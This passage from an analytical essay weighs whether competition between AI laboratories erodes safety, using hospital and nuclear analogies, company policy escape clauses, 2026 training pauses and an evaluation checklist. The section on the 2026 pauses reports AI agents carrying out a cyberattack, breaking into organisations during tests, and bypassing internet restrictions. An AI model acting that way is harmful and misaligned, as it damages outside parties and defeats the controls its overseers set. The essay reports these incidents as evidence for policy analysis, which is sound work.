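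Competition has had opposite effects in the same hospital system. In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Propper, Burgess and Gossage found that competition between English hospitals in the 1990s was associated with shorter waiting times but more deaths among heart attack patients. Hospitals seem to have cut waiting times, which buyers could see, at the expense of aspects of care that buyers couldn't see. After a reform in 2006, patients could choose their hospital and the government fixed the prices. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper found that competition then saved lives.

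Nuclear power is perhaps the most encouraging case. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved, though some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. A reactor shut down for repairs earns nothing, and a strict regulator watched every owner.

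These cases suggest that competition harms safety when buyers can't see it or don't benefit from it, and that competition may do no harm when accidents are expensive for the company and someone inspects it. Frontier AI resembles the emissions tests more than the reactors, because customers can't observe the danger and no regulator inspects AI laboratories as closely as nuclear plants. The reward for speed may also differ, since a reactor owner doesn't win the whole electricity market by starting up three months early. None of the cases provides a number that an analyst could put into a model of AI.

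### What AI companies wrote into their policies

AI companies' own safety policies are more direct evidence. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

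OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar escape clause, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change publicly, and to make it only if it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Under its policy, Anthropic resembles the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which waits only while it is ahead. OpenAI's clause resembles the copying strategies in evolutionary models. Both are evidence against models in which a company fixes its level of safety permanently. But we can't tell from them how strong the pressure to race is, because a company could want the option to respond to rivals whether that pressure is slight or intense. Anthropic may also have found its old promise too vague to apply.

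### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into three organisations during tests.

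OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This pause was broader and had no fixed end date.

These episodes show that a leading company will sometimes stop while its rivals keep going, which a model of nonstop racing can't explain. But the first pauses were too short to reveal much about how intense the race is. In Gan's model, a two-week delay lowers a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 32.5 percent and its expected payoff by about 1.4 percent. Even a company in a fierce race might accept that loss to avoid another attack, a lawsuit or new regulation.

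Rivals showed little sign of slowing down in response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. But the companies had trained these models earlier, so the launches don't show how fast the companies were doing research during the pause. The overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses isn't evidence of cooperation, since each company was reacting to break-ins by its own models.

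### The call to slow down together

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing capability research so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon said they supported this, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

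Nearly every race model predicts that companies will favour a slowdown that binds everyone. The leading company might also welcome a slowdown because it would preserve its lead. A company's public support for a slowdown therefore can't show which model is right, or even whether the company would comply.

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This promise is more informative because keeping it would require the company to give something up, and it is close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. If their model is right, research should slow once the evaluators are in place and rivals trust their reports. If Gan's model is right, research should not slow, because visibility alone doesn't change what a laboratory gains by arriving first.

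Testing an estimate would require weekly records of how much compute each company puts into capability research. The best test would be an event that held back one company for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as the 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after the US government imposed export controls. If other companies moved compute into or out of capability research during those days, the change would help show how they respond to a rival's delay. Companies don't publish such records, and even with them, a few events involving a few companies could be explained in several ways.

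### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. **What counts as the catastrophe, and over what period?** Estimates that differ in either can't be compared directly.

2. **What is the benchmark?** If it is a common rule, check how much delay the rule allows.

3. **Where does the danger at full speed come from?** Look for the original source, since several papers may rely on the same forecasting team.

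4. **Did the analyst assume the race?** Check whether the analyst chose a parameter to reproduce a certain speed.

5. **What happens at 10 percent danger?** An estimate that appears only with a high figure hides its most important assumption. If the model breaks down at the low figure, the report should explain why.

6. **Can competitors see each other and respond?** If they can in reality but not in the model, ask for a second model in which they can.

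7. **Who bears the loss?** Check whether the model counts harm to people outside the race.

8. **When does the safety work happen, and when does the danger stop?** Ask for the result if the last system stays dangerous for a few more months.

9. **Do companies change their behaviour when safety gets cheaper?** Check this in the benchmark as well as in the race.

10. **Are there several equilibria?** A report that gives only the safest one, or an average of them, should say so.

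11. **What observation would change the estimate?** If the analyst can't name one, treat the number as an illustration.
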